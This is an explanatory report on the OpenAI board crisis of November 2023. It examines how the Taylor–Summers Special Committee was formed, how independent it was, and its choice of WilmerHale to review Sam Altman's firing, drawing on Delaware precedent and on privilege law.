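# The OpenAI Board's Special Committee of 2023: Formation and Mandate

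## The firing, the return and the new three-person board

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors who had fired him left, and a new three-person board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo took over. Taylor and Summers then formed a Special Committee to oversee a review of the firing, and on December 8 Taylor announced that the law firm WilmerHale would carry it out.

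Both men had joined the board less than three weeks earlier, under a settlement that also reinstated Altman as chief executive. The settlement is hard to understand without knowing OpenAI's legal structure, which allowed four board members to dismiss the head of one of the world's most valuable startups without consulting its investors.

### A business under a nonprofit's board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities that match or exceed people's, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so they set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn a return of up to a fixed multiple of their stake (100 times for the first round of investors), and anything above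 that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) told investors that the nonprofit's board controlled the company, and each investor signed an agreement that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole investment. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

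*The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, by the nonprofit law specialists Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), describes how this control worked on paper. The nonprofit owned and controlled a small management company, which was the general partner of OpenAI LP, the partnership in which employees and outside investors held their interests. The management company also managed another subsidiary, in which Microsoft held a minority share. Whoever sat on the nonprofit's board therefore controlled every entity in the chain. The directors owed their legal duties to the nonprofit and its charitable purposes, and had no duty to earn investors a return.

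Investors had no seats on this board and, unlike shareholders in an ordinary company, could not vote to elect or remove directors. Confino (2023) explained this during the crisis in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. These limits applied even to Microsoft, which had committed some $13 billion.

Microsoft did have some power over OpenAI. Its first investment, in 2019, came with approval rights over "Major Decisions", including mergers, payouts to partners and changes to the company's structure, according to documents reviewed by GeekWire. The more than 200 documents came from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, later brought against the company. GeekWire's examples of major decisions do not include choosing the chief executive. Microsoft also had leverage outside the boardroom, because it supplied the computing power that OpenAI ran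 on and could hire OpenAI's people. Its ability to hire them turned out to matter a great deal.

### November 17 to 29, 2023

On the morning of the firing, the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and co-founder, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder and the chief scientist. The other three came from outside: D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner acted together against Altman and Brockman. According to GeekWire's account of the court exhibits, they told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, the night before the firing that she would be interim chief executive. At noon Pacific time on Friday, they told Altman he was fired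 and immediately published the news. Murati had told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman found out.

In its public statement, OpenAI (2023) gave one reason for firing Altman: after "a deliberative review process", the board had concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to do its job. It gave no example then or in the days after. The same statement announced that Brockman would step down as chairman but keep his post at the company, reporting to the new chief executive. He resigned within hours. According to Gordon (2023), in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*, he complained that the other directors had left him out of the decision.

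The directors gave a fuller account under oath in 2026, when Musk's suit came to trial. Toner testified that the board had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. Sutskever, whose testimony CBS News also reported, confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 describing a "consistent pattern of lying". In a recorded deposition, McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" and said the directors doubted that they could trust what the chief executive told them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). They were explaining their own decision more than two years later, so some caution is in order, but Sutskever's memo dates from the time. In November 2023 the public, the staff and the investors had only one phrase about candor, which largely explains both the revolt that followed and the demand for a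 review.

Over the weekend OpenAI's executives pressed the four directors to resign and bring Altman back. The directors refused, and on Sunday night they replaced Murati, who had been trying to rehire Altman and Brockman, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Nadella (2023) then announced in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. GeekWire found that Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up a new subsidiary over the weekend, with the papers ready to file on Monday morning, and that the company estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion.

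With the offer available, OpenAI's employees threatened in an open letter to leave for Microsoft. They told the directors that they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever, who had publicly apologized for his part in the firing, was among them. He later testified that he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. Venture investors were meanwhile exploring legal action to pressure the board. The near-unanimity of the staff is weak evidence about whether the firing was justified. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz point out that the signatories stood to gain from a company then worth a reported $80 to $90 billion, and they think the letter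 would have meant more from people without that interest.

Late on Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a "new initial board" of Taylor as chair, Summers and D'Angelo. Altman had texted that slate to Microsoft's executives the same day. The directors refused his request for a board seat, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Larry Summers, who more and more thinks ‘ChatGPT is coming for the cognitive class’* (Confino, 2023). Brockman did not regain his seat either. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* reported at the time that the new board would also commission an independent investigation into the events around the firing. The planned review was therefore public in the first days of the settlement, before the new directors had formally taken office.

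Altman and Taylor formally announced the changes on November 29, in messages that they sent to the staff and published. Murati went back to her old job. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, though Altman wrote that he hoped Sutskever would stay at the company. Microsoft gained an observer, who could attend board meetings but not vote. It gave up that seat about eight months later, as Windows Central's *Microsoft steps back from OpenAI board, will no longer hold observer seat* reported.

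### Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo

Taylor, a software executive, co-founded the workplace collaboration tool Quip and sold it to the business-software company Salesforce in 2016. He became Salesforce's co-chief executive in 2021 and left in January 2023. He was also the last chairman of Twitter's board before Musk bought the company for $44 billion, and Reuters, in a report carried by TechCentral, credited him with a key role in forcing the sale through. When he joined OpenAI's board, he was a director of the e-commerce company Shopify and had an AI startup, which he had launched in February 2023 with a former Google executive. Goswami and Capoot, in *Sam Altman’s back. Here’s who’s on the new OpenAI board*, could not establish whether he would keep working at the startup.

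Summers, an economist, was US Treasury secretary from 1999 to 2001, then president of Harvard University until 2006, and later led the National Economic Council under President Obama. He had no background in building AI, though he had spoken often about how it might affect white-collar work. He sat on several corporate boards, including that of Block, the payments company led by Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey. Confino reports that since 2011 Summers had also been a special adviser to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in OpenAI. He resigned from OpenAI's board in November 2025, after revelations about his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

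D'Angelo was the only member of the previous board who stayed on. A former chief technology officer of Facebook, he had been on OpenAI's board since 2018 and was developing an AI chat platform called Poe alongside his work at Quora. He had voted to fire Altman, and he reportedly also played a large part in the talks that brought Altman back. He was the only member of the new board with first-hand knowledge of why the previous board had acted, so any honest review of the firing would have to examine his own actions.

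### What the new board set out to do, and its first critics

In his message of November 29, Altman said the three directors would build out "a board of diverse perspectives", improve OpenAI's governance structure and oversee "an independent review of recent events". Taylor's message listed similar tasks but promised that "an independent committee of the Board" would oversee the review, a difference in wording that later became important. Taylor listed the review under stabilizing the organization, and Altman similarly described it as one of the steps that would let everyone "be confident in the stability of OpenAI". Neither man presented the review mainly as a way to find out whether the prior board had been right.

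The directors seem to have thought of themselves as caretakers. In a post the same day, Taylor (2023) wrote that he had many other commitments and intended to "step away" once the transitional tasks were complete. However, OpenAI's *Our structure* still lists him as chairman, and it shows that D'Angelo remains on the board and Altman has returned to it.

Complaints about the new board began almost as soon as OpenAI named it. Toner and McCauley had been the only women on the board, and their departure left three white men. Ashley Mayer, a venture capital executive quoted in Fortune (2023), called it "very 2023" that such a board should be "charged with ensuring AI benefits all of humanity". Corporate board recruiters interviewed for *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023) said the board was also too small to guard against groupthink and needed people with deep knowledge of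 AI, as well as legal and cybersecurity expertise. OpenAI did not reply to MacLellan's request for comment. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at the company, testified in 2026 that she had worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

In December two members of Congress, Emanuel Cleaver and Barbara Lee, wrote to Altman and the board urging them to "move expeditiously" on diversity, according to a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News, *OpenAI’s technology is upending our everyday lives*. OpenAI replied that it aimed to have a diverse board and that a search firm was helping it find candidates, The Hub News reported. This answer was fair but limited, since OpenAI had called the board "initial" from the start and press reports said it would grow to as many as nine seats.

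Other critics worried that the board would defer to Altman, a concern that bears more closely on the review. Mak Yuen Teen, who directs a center for investor protection at the National University of Singapore's business school, told Reuters that Altman now seemed "awfully powerful" and that the board might become "a rubber stamp". Musk wrote that the company needed directors who understood AI deeply and "will stand up to Sam". Patricia Lenkov, one of the recruiters MacLellan interviewed, thought instead that the board should present a united front and declare its "unequivocal support" for Altman, because instability at the top was hurting the company. Her advice made sense for calming a shaken workforce, but it is hard to see how a board could follow it and also oversee an open-minded inquiry into whether Altman's dismissal had been justified.

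The board consisted of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo until March 2024, when OpenAI announced new members together with the outcome of the review. Any committee the board formed before then had to draw its members from these three.

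## A committee of two: how it was formed and how independent it was

A special committee is a small group of directors that a board appoints to handle a matter the full board is badly placed to judge, usually because of a conflict of interest. The conflict may be actual or potential, and may affect directors, officers or controlling stockholders (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Special Committees in Conflict Transactions*, 2026). Markel and Fedner (2022) write in *Internal Investigations*, a practice note for lawyers, that a board typically forms a special committee to investigate a matter when it doubts that the company can do so independently, for example because the allegations concern senior managers or some of the directors.

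Both problems were present at OpenAI. The prior board (the directors in office on November 17, 2023) had accused the chief executive of a lack of candor, and he now had his job back. Any employee who investigated the firing would have worked for him, and nearly all employees had signed the letter demanding that the directors resign. D'Angelo, one of the four directors who had voted to fire him, still held one of the three seats on the initial board.

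### What counts as independent

The best-developed test comes from Delaware, where most US corporations are registered and whose standards companies elsewhere often borrow. Two Delaware decisions are especially useful here, both from derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on a company's behalf, often against its own directors. A board facing such a suit may appoint a committee to decide whether the company should let it continue, and courts have had to determine when to trust the committee's decision.

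In *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981), a shareholder had sued every member of the board. Four years later, after some turnover, the board appointed two new directors as an "Independent Investigation Committee" to examine the suit. The Delaware Supreme Court held that such a committee could ask a judge to dismiss a case, subject to a two-step test. According to Casebriefs, the company must first prove that the committee was independent, acted in good faith and investigated reasonably. The judge then decides, using their own business judgment, whether the suit should end. In a passage quoted in Sidley's *Court of Chancery Issues Reminder Regarding Utility of Properly Formed SLCs* (2021), the court warned that directors "passing judgment on fellow directors" might sympathize with them and think "there but for the grace of God go I".

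*In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (Strine, 2003) shows how strictly a judge can apply the requirement of independence. Shareholders had accused four Oracle directors, including the chief executive, Larry Ellison, of selling stock while knowing that the company would miss its earnings forecast. Oracle gave the investigation to a committee of two directors who had joined the board more than half a year after the quarter in question. Their lawyers interviewed 70 witnesses, and the committee's 1,110-page report concluded that Oracle should not pursue the claims.

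Strine, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, refused to dismiss the suit. Both committee members were professors at Stanford. One defendant also taught there and had once taught one of the committee members, another had directed millions of dollars to the university, and Ellison had been considering gifts that included a $170 million scholarship program. Strine held that directors lack independence if "for any substantial reason" they cannot decide with only the company's interests in mind, and that friendship, collegiality and standing among one's peers can be such reasons, as well as money. He did not find that the professors had been dishonest or that anyone controlled them. But the committee had to dispel doubts about its independence, and it had not done so in its 1,110-page report.

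These rulings can guide a judgment about OpenAI's committee, but they do not govern it. The committee was overseeing a review for a nonprofit, which has no shareholders, so it had no shareholder suit to dismiss. It also did not have to prove its independence to a judge before anyone could rely on its work. The main points that still apply are Strine's question and his view that a thorough investigation does not make up for a doubtful choice of investigators.

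### From a term of the settlement to a committee

The plan for a review seems to slightly predate the deal that brought Altman back. On November 22, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported, citing a person familiar with the talks, that an independent investigation into Altman and the events behind his removal would continue. The investigation was already public earlier that week.

Reports of the settlement differed on which side had conceded the review. Platformer counted the investigation among the concessions that the prior board won by holding out for a few days, along with D'Angelo's seat and some input for the departing directors on who would join the new board. Altman's side had at first wanted every director to resign. Wodecki (2023), in *Sam Altman Returns as OpenAI CEO − to a New Board*, citing The Verge, similarly wrote that Altman had agreed to an internal investigation of his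 conduct. The Day reported instead that the board had agreed to an investigation, which would cover all aspects of recent events, including Altman's role. Both versions could be true if each side wanted the other's behavior examined. That is a guess, since much of the reporting rests on unnamed sources, but it would explain why the people overseeing the review had to be acceptable to both sides.

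Altman's and Taylor's messages of November 29 described the review differently. Altman wrote that all three directors would oversee it, which, taken literally, would have had D'Angelo overseeing an examination of his own vote. Taylor promised an independent committee, which could leave D'Angelo out. The two messages went out together, so Altman was probably writing loosely about the board's work as a whole.

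On December 8 Taylor wrote that the board had "convened a committee consisting of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers". In November he had written that the board would convene one, so the board must have formed it in the nine days between. His update begins with "As previously stated", although the published November messages had not named the members. It also drops the word "independent". That may mean nothing in so short a text, but neither message explains what made these two directors independent or how the board had checked.

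Neither message uses the name "Special Committee," which appears in the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024. The summary dates the hiring of WilmerHale to December 8, so the Special Committee is almost certainly the same body as Taylor's committee of two.

### Distance from the firing

The committee looks independent on this point. Taylor and Summers were not directors when the prior board fired Altman, so they had no vote to defend. D'Angelo, who did have one, was not on the committee. OpenAI does not explain his absence in either of its two texts, but an obvious possible reason is his direct involvement in the conduct under investigation, which Markel and Fedner put first on their list of common conflicts.

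Without him, only two directors were left. Markel and Fedner recommend at least two independent directors on an investigating committee, and preferably three. The law firm Young Conaway's guide *When (Or Not) To Create A Special Board Committee* accepts two members but advises against one, citing a Delaware judge's remark that a committee's sole member must be "like Caesar's wife, beyond reproach". OpenAI's committee was therefore small but within normal practice. On a small committee, each member's own ties matter more because there are fewer colleagues to offset them.

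The board could have recruited more directors first. Markel and Fedner suggest this for boards that are short of independent members, and OpenAI was already searching for candidates. It announced no new directors until March 2024, when the review was over, so waiting might have delayed the review by months. Markel and Fedner also say that directors added for an investigation should expect to stay on afterward. Taylor had said he meant to leave once the transition was complete, although he stayed. But a director who does not want to keep the seat arguably has less reason to please the chief executive.

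The committee's two members, Taylor and Summers, were also a majority of the three-person board. If they agreed, they could pass their own recommendations whatever D'Angelo thought. This protected them from interference, because no other directors could bury or soften their decisions, but it also removed a check. On a board of nine, they would have had to persuade at least three colleagues. Unless the incoming directors also voted, the board that followed the Special Committee's recommendation was just the committee and D'Angelo, although OpenAI's March 2024 announcement made it sound as though a second body had weighed the matter.

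D'Angelo's presence on the board raises the concern in *Zapata* about directors judging one another. Taylor and Summers had to assess the conduct of a man they were running OpenAI's board with every week. Taylor and D'Angelo had also both been executives at Facebook, a tie that Strine would have wanted to know about, though it is slight on its own. Any sympathy for D'Angelo would presumably have favored the prior board, while most of the other ties favored Altman.

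### Distance from Altman

On November 21, before OpenAI announced the settlement, Altman discussed the new board by text with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives, chief technology officer Kevin Scott and president Brad Smith. The thread became an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*, in which Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying the nonprofit's mission and Microsoft of helping them. On May 11, 2026, the day Nadella testified, the jury in Oakland, California, saw texts between him and Altman about the board, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

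Earlier in the day, a five-member board was under discussion, with Summers confirmed and other seats open. The Microsoft executives reviewed candidates and objected to some. Scott's reaction to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, was a "strong strong no". Nadella admitted on the stand that he had opposed Greene and another candidate, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI.

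By evening, according to GeekWire, Altman was proposing a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself back as chief executive and Taylor handling the investigation into Altman's firing. Smith objected to Summers, writing "Your future would be decided by Larry" and calling him "smart but so mercurial" and the idea "too risky". Altman replied that he would accept it "given my conversations with him" and the state of the talks. He wrote, "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked whether Microsoft could accept it too, and Nadella asked for Summers's phone number.

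The way the committee was formed makes it harder to call the committee independent. Sam Altman, whose dismissal was under review, had proposed both future members, had talked with at least one of them beforehand, and knew which of them was supposed to handle the investigation. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, also had a chance to object.

But the texts do not show that Altman got the reviewers he wanted. People say "I'd accept it" about terms that someone else has pressed on them, and Altman was negotiating that day with directors who could still legally refuse. Smith's warning also counts in favor of the committee's independence, because Microsoft's top lawyer evidently thought that Summers might decide against Altman.

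Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist in 2024 to an article by Toner and McCauley. They wrote that the former board, which had included both women, had asked them to serve, and that their first step was to commission an outside review. This is consistent with the report that departing directors had a say in the new board. It shows who issued the invitation, which only the prior board could do, but not who first suggested the names, and it is compatible with everything in the texts. Most likely, each side could block a candidate and neither side blocked Taylor or Summers. People often choose arbitrators in a similar way, but an arbitrator does not normally go on to chair the board that supervises one of the parties.

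Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions, according to GeekWire's report from the trial. He was legally right, since Microsoft had no seat and no vote. But Microsoft had also just offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and a board in that position would hesitate to ignore it. One person Nadella suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, did join the board in March 2024, though that does not prove she joined because of him. His answer also concerns only Microsoft's influence, not Altman's.

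Musk's side chose the exhibits to support its own claims, and the thread contains only Altman's and Microsoft's half of the day's talks. The trial did not resolve what the thread meant. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, an advisory jury found on May 18, 2026 that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, so neither had to decide whether anyone had improperly shaped OpenAI's board.

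The *Oracle* ruling helps somewhat in judging the conversations between Altman and Summers. One of the two Stanford professors, Joseph Grundfest, had met Ellison and another of the accused before he joined Oracle's board, asked them about the allegations and found their answers plausible. Strine did not think this meant Grundfest had prejudged the case, though he thought the committee's report should have mentioned it. By that standard, talking to Altman would not have disqualified Summers. OpenAI still ought to have disclosed the conversations when it named him, and the December 8 update does not mention them.

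Strine contrasted Grundfest with the chairman of a committee at the healthcare company HealthSouth, who had announced in a press release, before his committee investigated, that the chief executive had not acted with wrongful intent. Taylor's message for the board on November 29 was milder: "We are thrilled that Sam, Mira and Greg are back together leading the company". He did not say that the prior board had been wrong, and a new chairman trying to calm a shaken staff had little choice but to welcome the chief executive's return. Still, he had publicly welcomed the result of the settlement before the review of what led to it had begun. A finding that Altman should not have come back would have been awkward for both Taylor and Summers, since the settlement that brought him back had also put them on the board.

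In his message that day, Altman thanked Taylor and Summers, among others, for having "put their lives on hold" during the crisis. He also listed the directors' tasks, including the review of his own firing, and said he looked forward to "working closely" with them on those tasks.

Lawyers try to prevent such close contact, and Markel and Fedner advise committee members to limit their dealings with any officer under investigation where feasible. This was scarcely feasible for Taylor, who chaired a three-person board that was rebuilding the company's governance while Altman ran it. A committee member with no other role on the board could have limited contact more easily. In their reply in The Economist, Taylor and Summers wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" during six months of "nearly daily contact with the company". About half of that period fell within the review. They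 offered this as evidence of Altman's character, but it is also evidence that they were forming a good opinion of how he treated them while they were judging how he had treated the previous board.

### Business interests

Taylor's AI startup, Sierra, was an OpenAI customer. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (March 2024) noted that Sierra and D'Angelo's Quora both ran chatbots that relied partly on OpenAI's technology. Delaware judges have treated ongoing business relationships as a reason to doubt a director's independence. Markel and Fedner cite *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), in which the court counted a mutually beneficial relationship between a director and a company's controlling shareholder as a conflict.

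Sierra's link was weaker because it was with OpenAI rather than with Altman personally, and many startups were building on the same models. How much it mattered would depend on how easily Sierra could have switched to another supplier. A customer mainly wants a supplier that keeps working, which doesn't by itself imply a view on the firing. But in late 2023 almost all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave unless Altman returned, so the company's stability was hard to separate from his position. Taylor therefore had a modest commercial reason to prefer an outcome that kept the company's leadership in place.

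Summers had a comparable tie through Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm he advised, which stood to lose money on its stake in OpenAI if the staff left. An advisory role is looser than a partnership, and it is weak evidence that Summers weighed the firm's stake in judging Altman's conduct. But under Strine's test the committee would have had to explain such a tie, and OpenAI did not mention either man's business interests when it announced who would oversee the review.

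Summers resigned from OpenAI's board in November 2025 over emails showing that he had stayed on friendly terms with Jeffrey Epstein long after Epstein pleaded guilty to soliciting prostitution from an underage girl (Kruesi and Ramer, 2025, *Harvard students capture Larry Summers insisting 'it's very important'*). Summers called the association a "major error in judgement". The emails damaged his standing, but their release is not evidence of a tie to Altman or of bias in 2023. His departure left Taylor as the only member of the committee still on the board.

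## Hiring WilmerHale and the December 8 announcement

Taylor announced the committee's choice of lawyers on December 8, 2023, in a four-sentence update that OpenAI posted beneath the messages of November 29. He named himself and Summers as the committee and wrote that it had "interviewed several leading law firms to conduct the review". The committee "ultimately selected Anjan Sahni and Hallie B. Levin from WilmerHale", a large American firm known for handling corporate and political crises.

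It matters that the committee chose the firm, because one picked by Altman or the company's legal department would have owed the job to people whose conduct it had to examine. Taylor did not name the other firms the committee considered or explain why it preferred WilmerHale. He also did not say whether WilmerHale had ever worked for OpenAI, Microsoft or anyone involved in the firing, which would have been more useful to outsiders. Law firms routinely check for such conflicts before taking on a client, so WilmerHale presumably did, but OpenAI did not publish the result.

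The committee was at most nine days old when Taylor announced its choice of law firm. Taylor and Summers may have started approaching firms before it was formed, since the review had been part of the settlement talks.

Taylor wrote in his update that the two lawyers had "extensive experience" and that the board had "full confidence in their ability to conduct an effective and timely review". He set no deadline, and the review took exactly three months. A quick review was valuable to the company because its chief executive was working under an unexplained accusation. Taylor did not promise to publish anything, so people outside the committee could not tell from the update whether they would ever learn what the lawyers found.

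In the last sentence, he wrote that "while the review is ongoing", the board would keep strengthening governance and recruiting directors. With only three members, it could hardly have put this off, but it might redesign OpenAI's governance before it understood how the old arrangements had failed. Taylor and Summers sat on both the board and the committee, and WilmerHale briefed them as the review progressed, which probably reduced this risk.

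### Sahni and Levin

WilmerHale (2023) announced in June that it had elected Sahni managing partner, the head of the firm. He was due to start in January, a few weeks into the OpenAI review. He had joined the firm's New York office more than 20 years earlier and left in 2005 to become a federal prosecutor in Manhattan, where he led the securities and commodities fraud unit. He was also co-chief of a terrorism unit, according to WilmerHale's *Financial Times Names Anjan Sahni Among 50 Leaders* (2026). He returned to the firm in 2015 to represent companies, boards and executives in investigations. He has led a dozen federal criminal trials since 2005, according to WilmerHale's *Anjan Sahni*. In 2023 his clients included Caroline Ellison, the deputy of the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried, who cooperated with prosecutors in the fraud case against Bankman-Fried.

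Levin, a trial lawyer, joined the firm as a partner in New York in November 2016, and WilmerHale (2016) praised her as a "stand-up trial lawyer". By August 2023 she was co-chair of the firm's trial practice and had more than 25 years of experience in commercial disputes, according to WilmerHale's *Hallie Levin Named a Top 250 Woman in Litigation by Benchmark Litigation* (2023). Her best-known case was the antitrust trial over the merger of the phone companies T-Mobile and Sprint, which 13 states and the District of Columbia failed to block. She was co-lead counsel for T-Mobile and examined its chief executive on the stand, according to WilmerHale's *Hallie Levin*.

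These are the firm's own promotional accounts, but the careers are easy to check and suit a review in which much of the work would be reading documents and questioning executives who disagreed with one another. Sahni's promotion is harder to weigh because it suggests both that WilmerHale gave the assignment high priority and that one of the review's two leaders would also be running a law firm for most of it.

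### How the legal press received the choice

The first reports, on the evening of December 8, added little to Taylor's update. *WilmerHale Hired To Probe Sam Altman's Ouster From OpenAI* (Berg, 2023) described the two lawyers as experienced, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023) relayed Taylor's account of the selection.

The announcement came during a difficult week for WilmerHale. At a House hearing on December 5, members of Congress questioned the presidents of Harvard, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT about antisemitism on their campuses. The firm had prepared the presidents of Harvard and Penn and had met with MIT's leadership, according to Axios' *University PR pain points after congressional hearing on antisemitism* (2023). Asked whether calling for the genocide of Jews broke their rules of conduct, the presidents gave narrow,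 legalistic answers while two WilmerHale partners sat behind them. Penn's president, Liz Magill, resigned within days. Bloomberg Government's *College Presidents at Hearing Should Have Spoken From the Heart* (2023) noted that by December 13 people were debating how well the firm had prepared the presidents.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023) described the OpenAI review as a chance for the firm to move past the hearing. Peter Zeughauser, who advises law firms on management, told the outlet that people had questioned WilmerHale's advice but that its long experience was still "worth a lot" to clients.

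The hearing is weak evidence of how good the review would be. Preparing a witness for hostile questions takes different skills from investigating a company, and OpenAI did not hire the partners at the hearing, Alyssa DaCunha and Felicia Ellsworth. Summers, a former president of Harvard, almost certainly knew about the episode, and he and Taylor chose the firm anyway. A firm with a reputation to repair might be especially thorough, but it might also be especially keen to please a prominent client.

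Simon Gaugush, a former federal prosecutor now in private practice, told Bloomberg Law that the review "feels more like a showpiece" meant to restore the confidence of investors and of employees upset by Altman's removal. He was an outsider guessing at the motive less than two weeks after the hiring, but his view fits with Taylor's description of the review as part of stabilizing the organization.

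### The client, the privilege and the report

OpenAI wrote in its March 2024 summary that the Special Committee "retained" WilmerHale, so the committee was the client, or at least acted for OpenAI as the client. The lawyers took instructions from Taylor and Summers and had no duty to report to Altman, the prior board, the staff or the public. People who call a law firm's investigation independent usually mean that the firm is independent of those under investigation, since it is never independent of the client, who sets the questions, pays the bill and receives the answers.

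Hiring lawyers, rather than consultants or a retired judge acting alone, also brings in attorney-client privilege, which lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer made to obtain legal advice. The privilege protects companies as well as individuals, a principle that McGuireWoods (2025) traces to the 1981 Supreme Court case *Upjohn v. United States*. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, told Bloomberg Law that boards favor law firms for investigations partly because they can learn about internal problems under the privilege's protection.

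A federal appeals court read this protection broadly in October 2025. Shareholders of FirstEnergy, a company implicated in an Ohio bribery scheme, wanted the files of two internal investigations by outside lawyers, and a trial judge ordered the company to hand them over. Heller, Ongun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Court Upholds Privilege in Internal Investigations* that the appeals court reversed the order, holding that the privilege applied even though FirstEnergy had used the advice to make business decisions. The files also qualified as "work product", meaning material prepared because a party expects litigation. The court held that FirstEnergy did not waive either protection by telling its auditor the bare conclusions. The ruling came after OpenAI's review and does not bind courts in California, but it describes the protection that a board hiring a firm like WilmerHale would hope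 for.

The privilege can keep the lawyers' analysis of the evidence secret, but it does not cover the underlying facts. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in Musk's case against OpenAI, illustrated this with a hypothetical, the Daily Journal reported. If a lawyer tells a researcher to change a report, that instruction can stay secret, but the researcher can still testify about what the original report contained. Likewise, hiring WilmerHale did not make the facts of the firing privileged. MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025) reports that a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give Musk documents about the firing in July 2025. The former directors later testified.

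The client decides whether to give up that protection, and a client that publishes part of what its lawyers found may lose more than it intended. This happened to Baylor University after it hired the law firm Pepper Hamilton to examine its handling of sexual assault complaints. The lawyers reported orally to Baylor's regents, and the university then released 13 pages of findings (The Texas Tribune, 2017) and 105 recommendations. A judge ruled in 2017 that this publication had waived the privilege over the information Baylor had given the firm, though the lawyers' own notes and memos stayed protected for the time being (Presnell on Privileges, 2017). In 2020 the court ordered Baylor to produce the lawyers' work product as well (Presnell on Privileges, *Major Decision*, 2020).

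After Baylor's experience, a cautious lawyer would probably advise a client to publish either very little or a full report whose consequences it has accepted in advance. OpenAI's summary is about 400 words long and gives conclusions without the evidence. It is closer to what FirstEnergy told its auditor than to what Baylor published, and fear of a waiver may well have been one reason it is so short.

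OpenAI wrote that WilmerHale "briefed the Special Committee several times", and its summary does not mention a written report. PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm's OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026), relaying Reuters, said that OpenAI "has not made the report public". This implies that a written report exists, but it may just be loose wording.

An oral briefing is faster than a written report. According to an item on Baylor University's website, two of its regents said that a written report could have delayed Baylor's process by about nine months, which is three times the length of OpenAI's whole review. A briefing also leaves no finished document for an opponent or a regulator to demand. This was a concern for OpenAI because the Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating whether the company had misled its investors, as GZERO Media reported during the review. A written report,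 however, records the findings and evidence so that later directors can read them and outsiders can test them, if they are allowed to see the report. A briefing leaves only the listeners' notes and memories, and the listeners choose what to pass on. James Park, who teaches corporate governance at UCLA, warned in December 2023 that with regulators already interested in OpenAI, secrecy might look "like they have something to hide".

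Keeping the details private limited how OpenAI could use the review in court. In February 2026, Musk asked Gonzalez Rogers to keep the review from the jury, arguing that OpenAI wanted to present a one-sided summary while limiting his side's ability to scrutinize the investigation. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), she allowed witnesses to mention that OpenAI had consulted lawyers, but not to testify that "a prominent law firm conducted an independent investigation upon which OpenAI ...". She excluded that testimony because it would require a "mini-trial" about the investigation, and she did not find anything wrong with WilmerHale's work. The review had been meant to give people confidence in OpenAI's leadership, but OpenAI could not use it for that purpose in front of a jury.

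### WilmerHale at Michigan, 2020

WilmerHale's clients sometimes publish its reports in full. In January 2020, the University of Michigan's Board of Regents hired the firm to investigate sexual misconduct allegations against the provost, Martin Philbert. WilmerHale released its report on July 31. The University Record's *Report details decades of sexual misconduct by former provost Philbert* gives its length as 88 pages, while The Dartmouth's *Hanlon knew of sexual misconduct claims against Michigan administrator while provost* gives 94, perhaps by counting front matter or appendices. The firm had collected more than 6 million documents and interviewed 128 people, though Philbert refused to take part.

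The regents received the report when the public did, so they had no chance to soften it. They recalled in their *Statement of the Board of Regents* that the university had promised "a thorough, complete and transparent examination" when the allegations surfaced.

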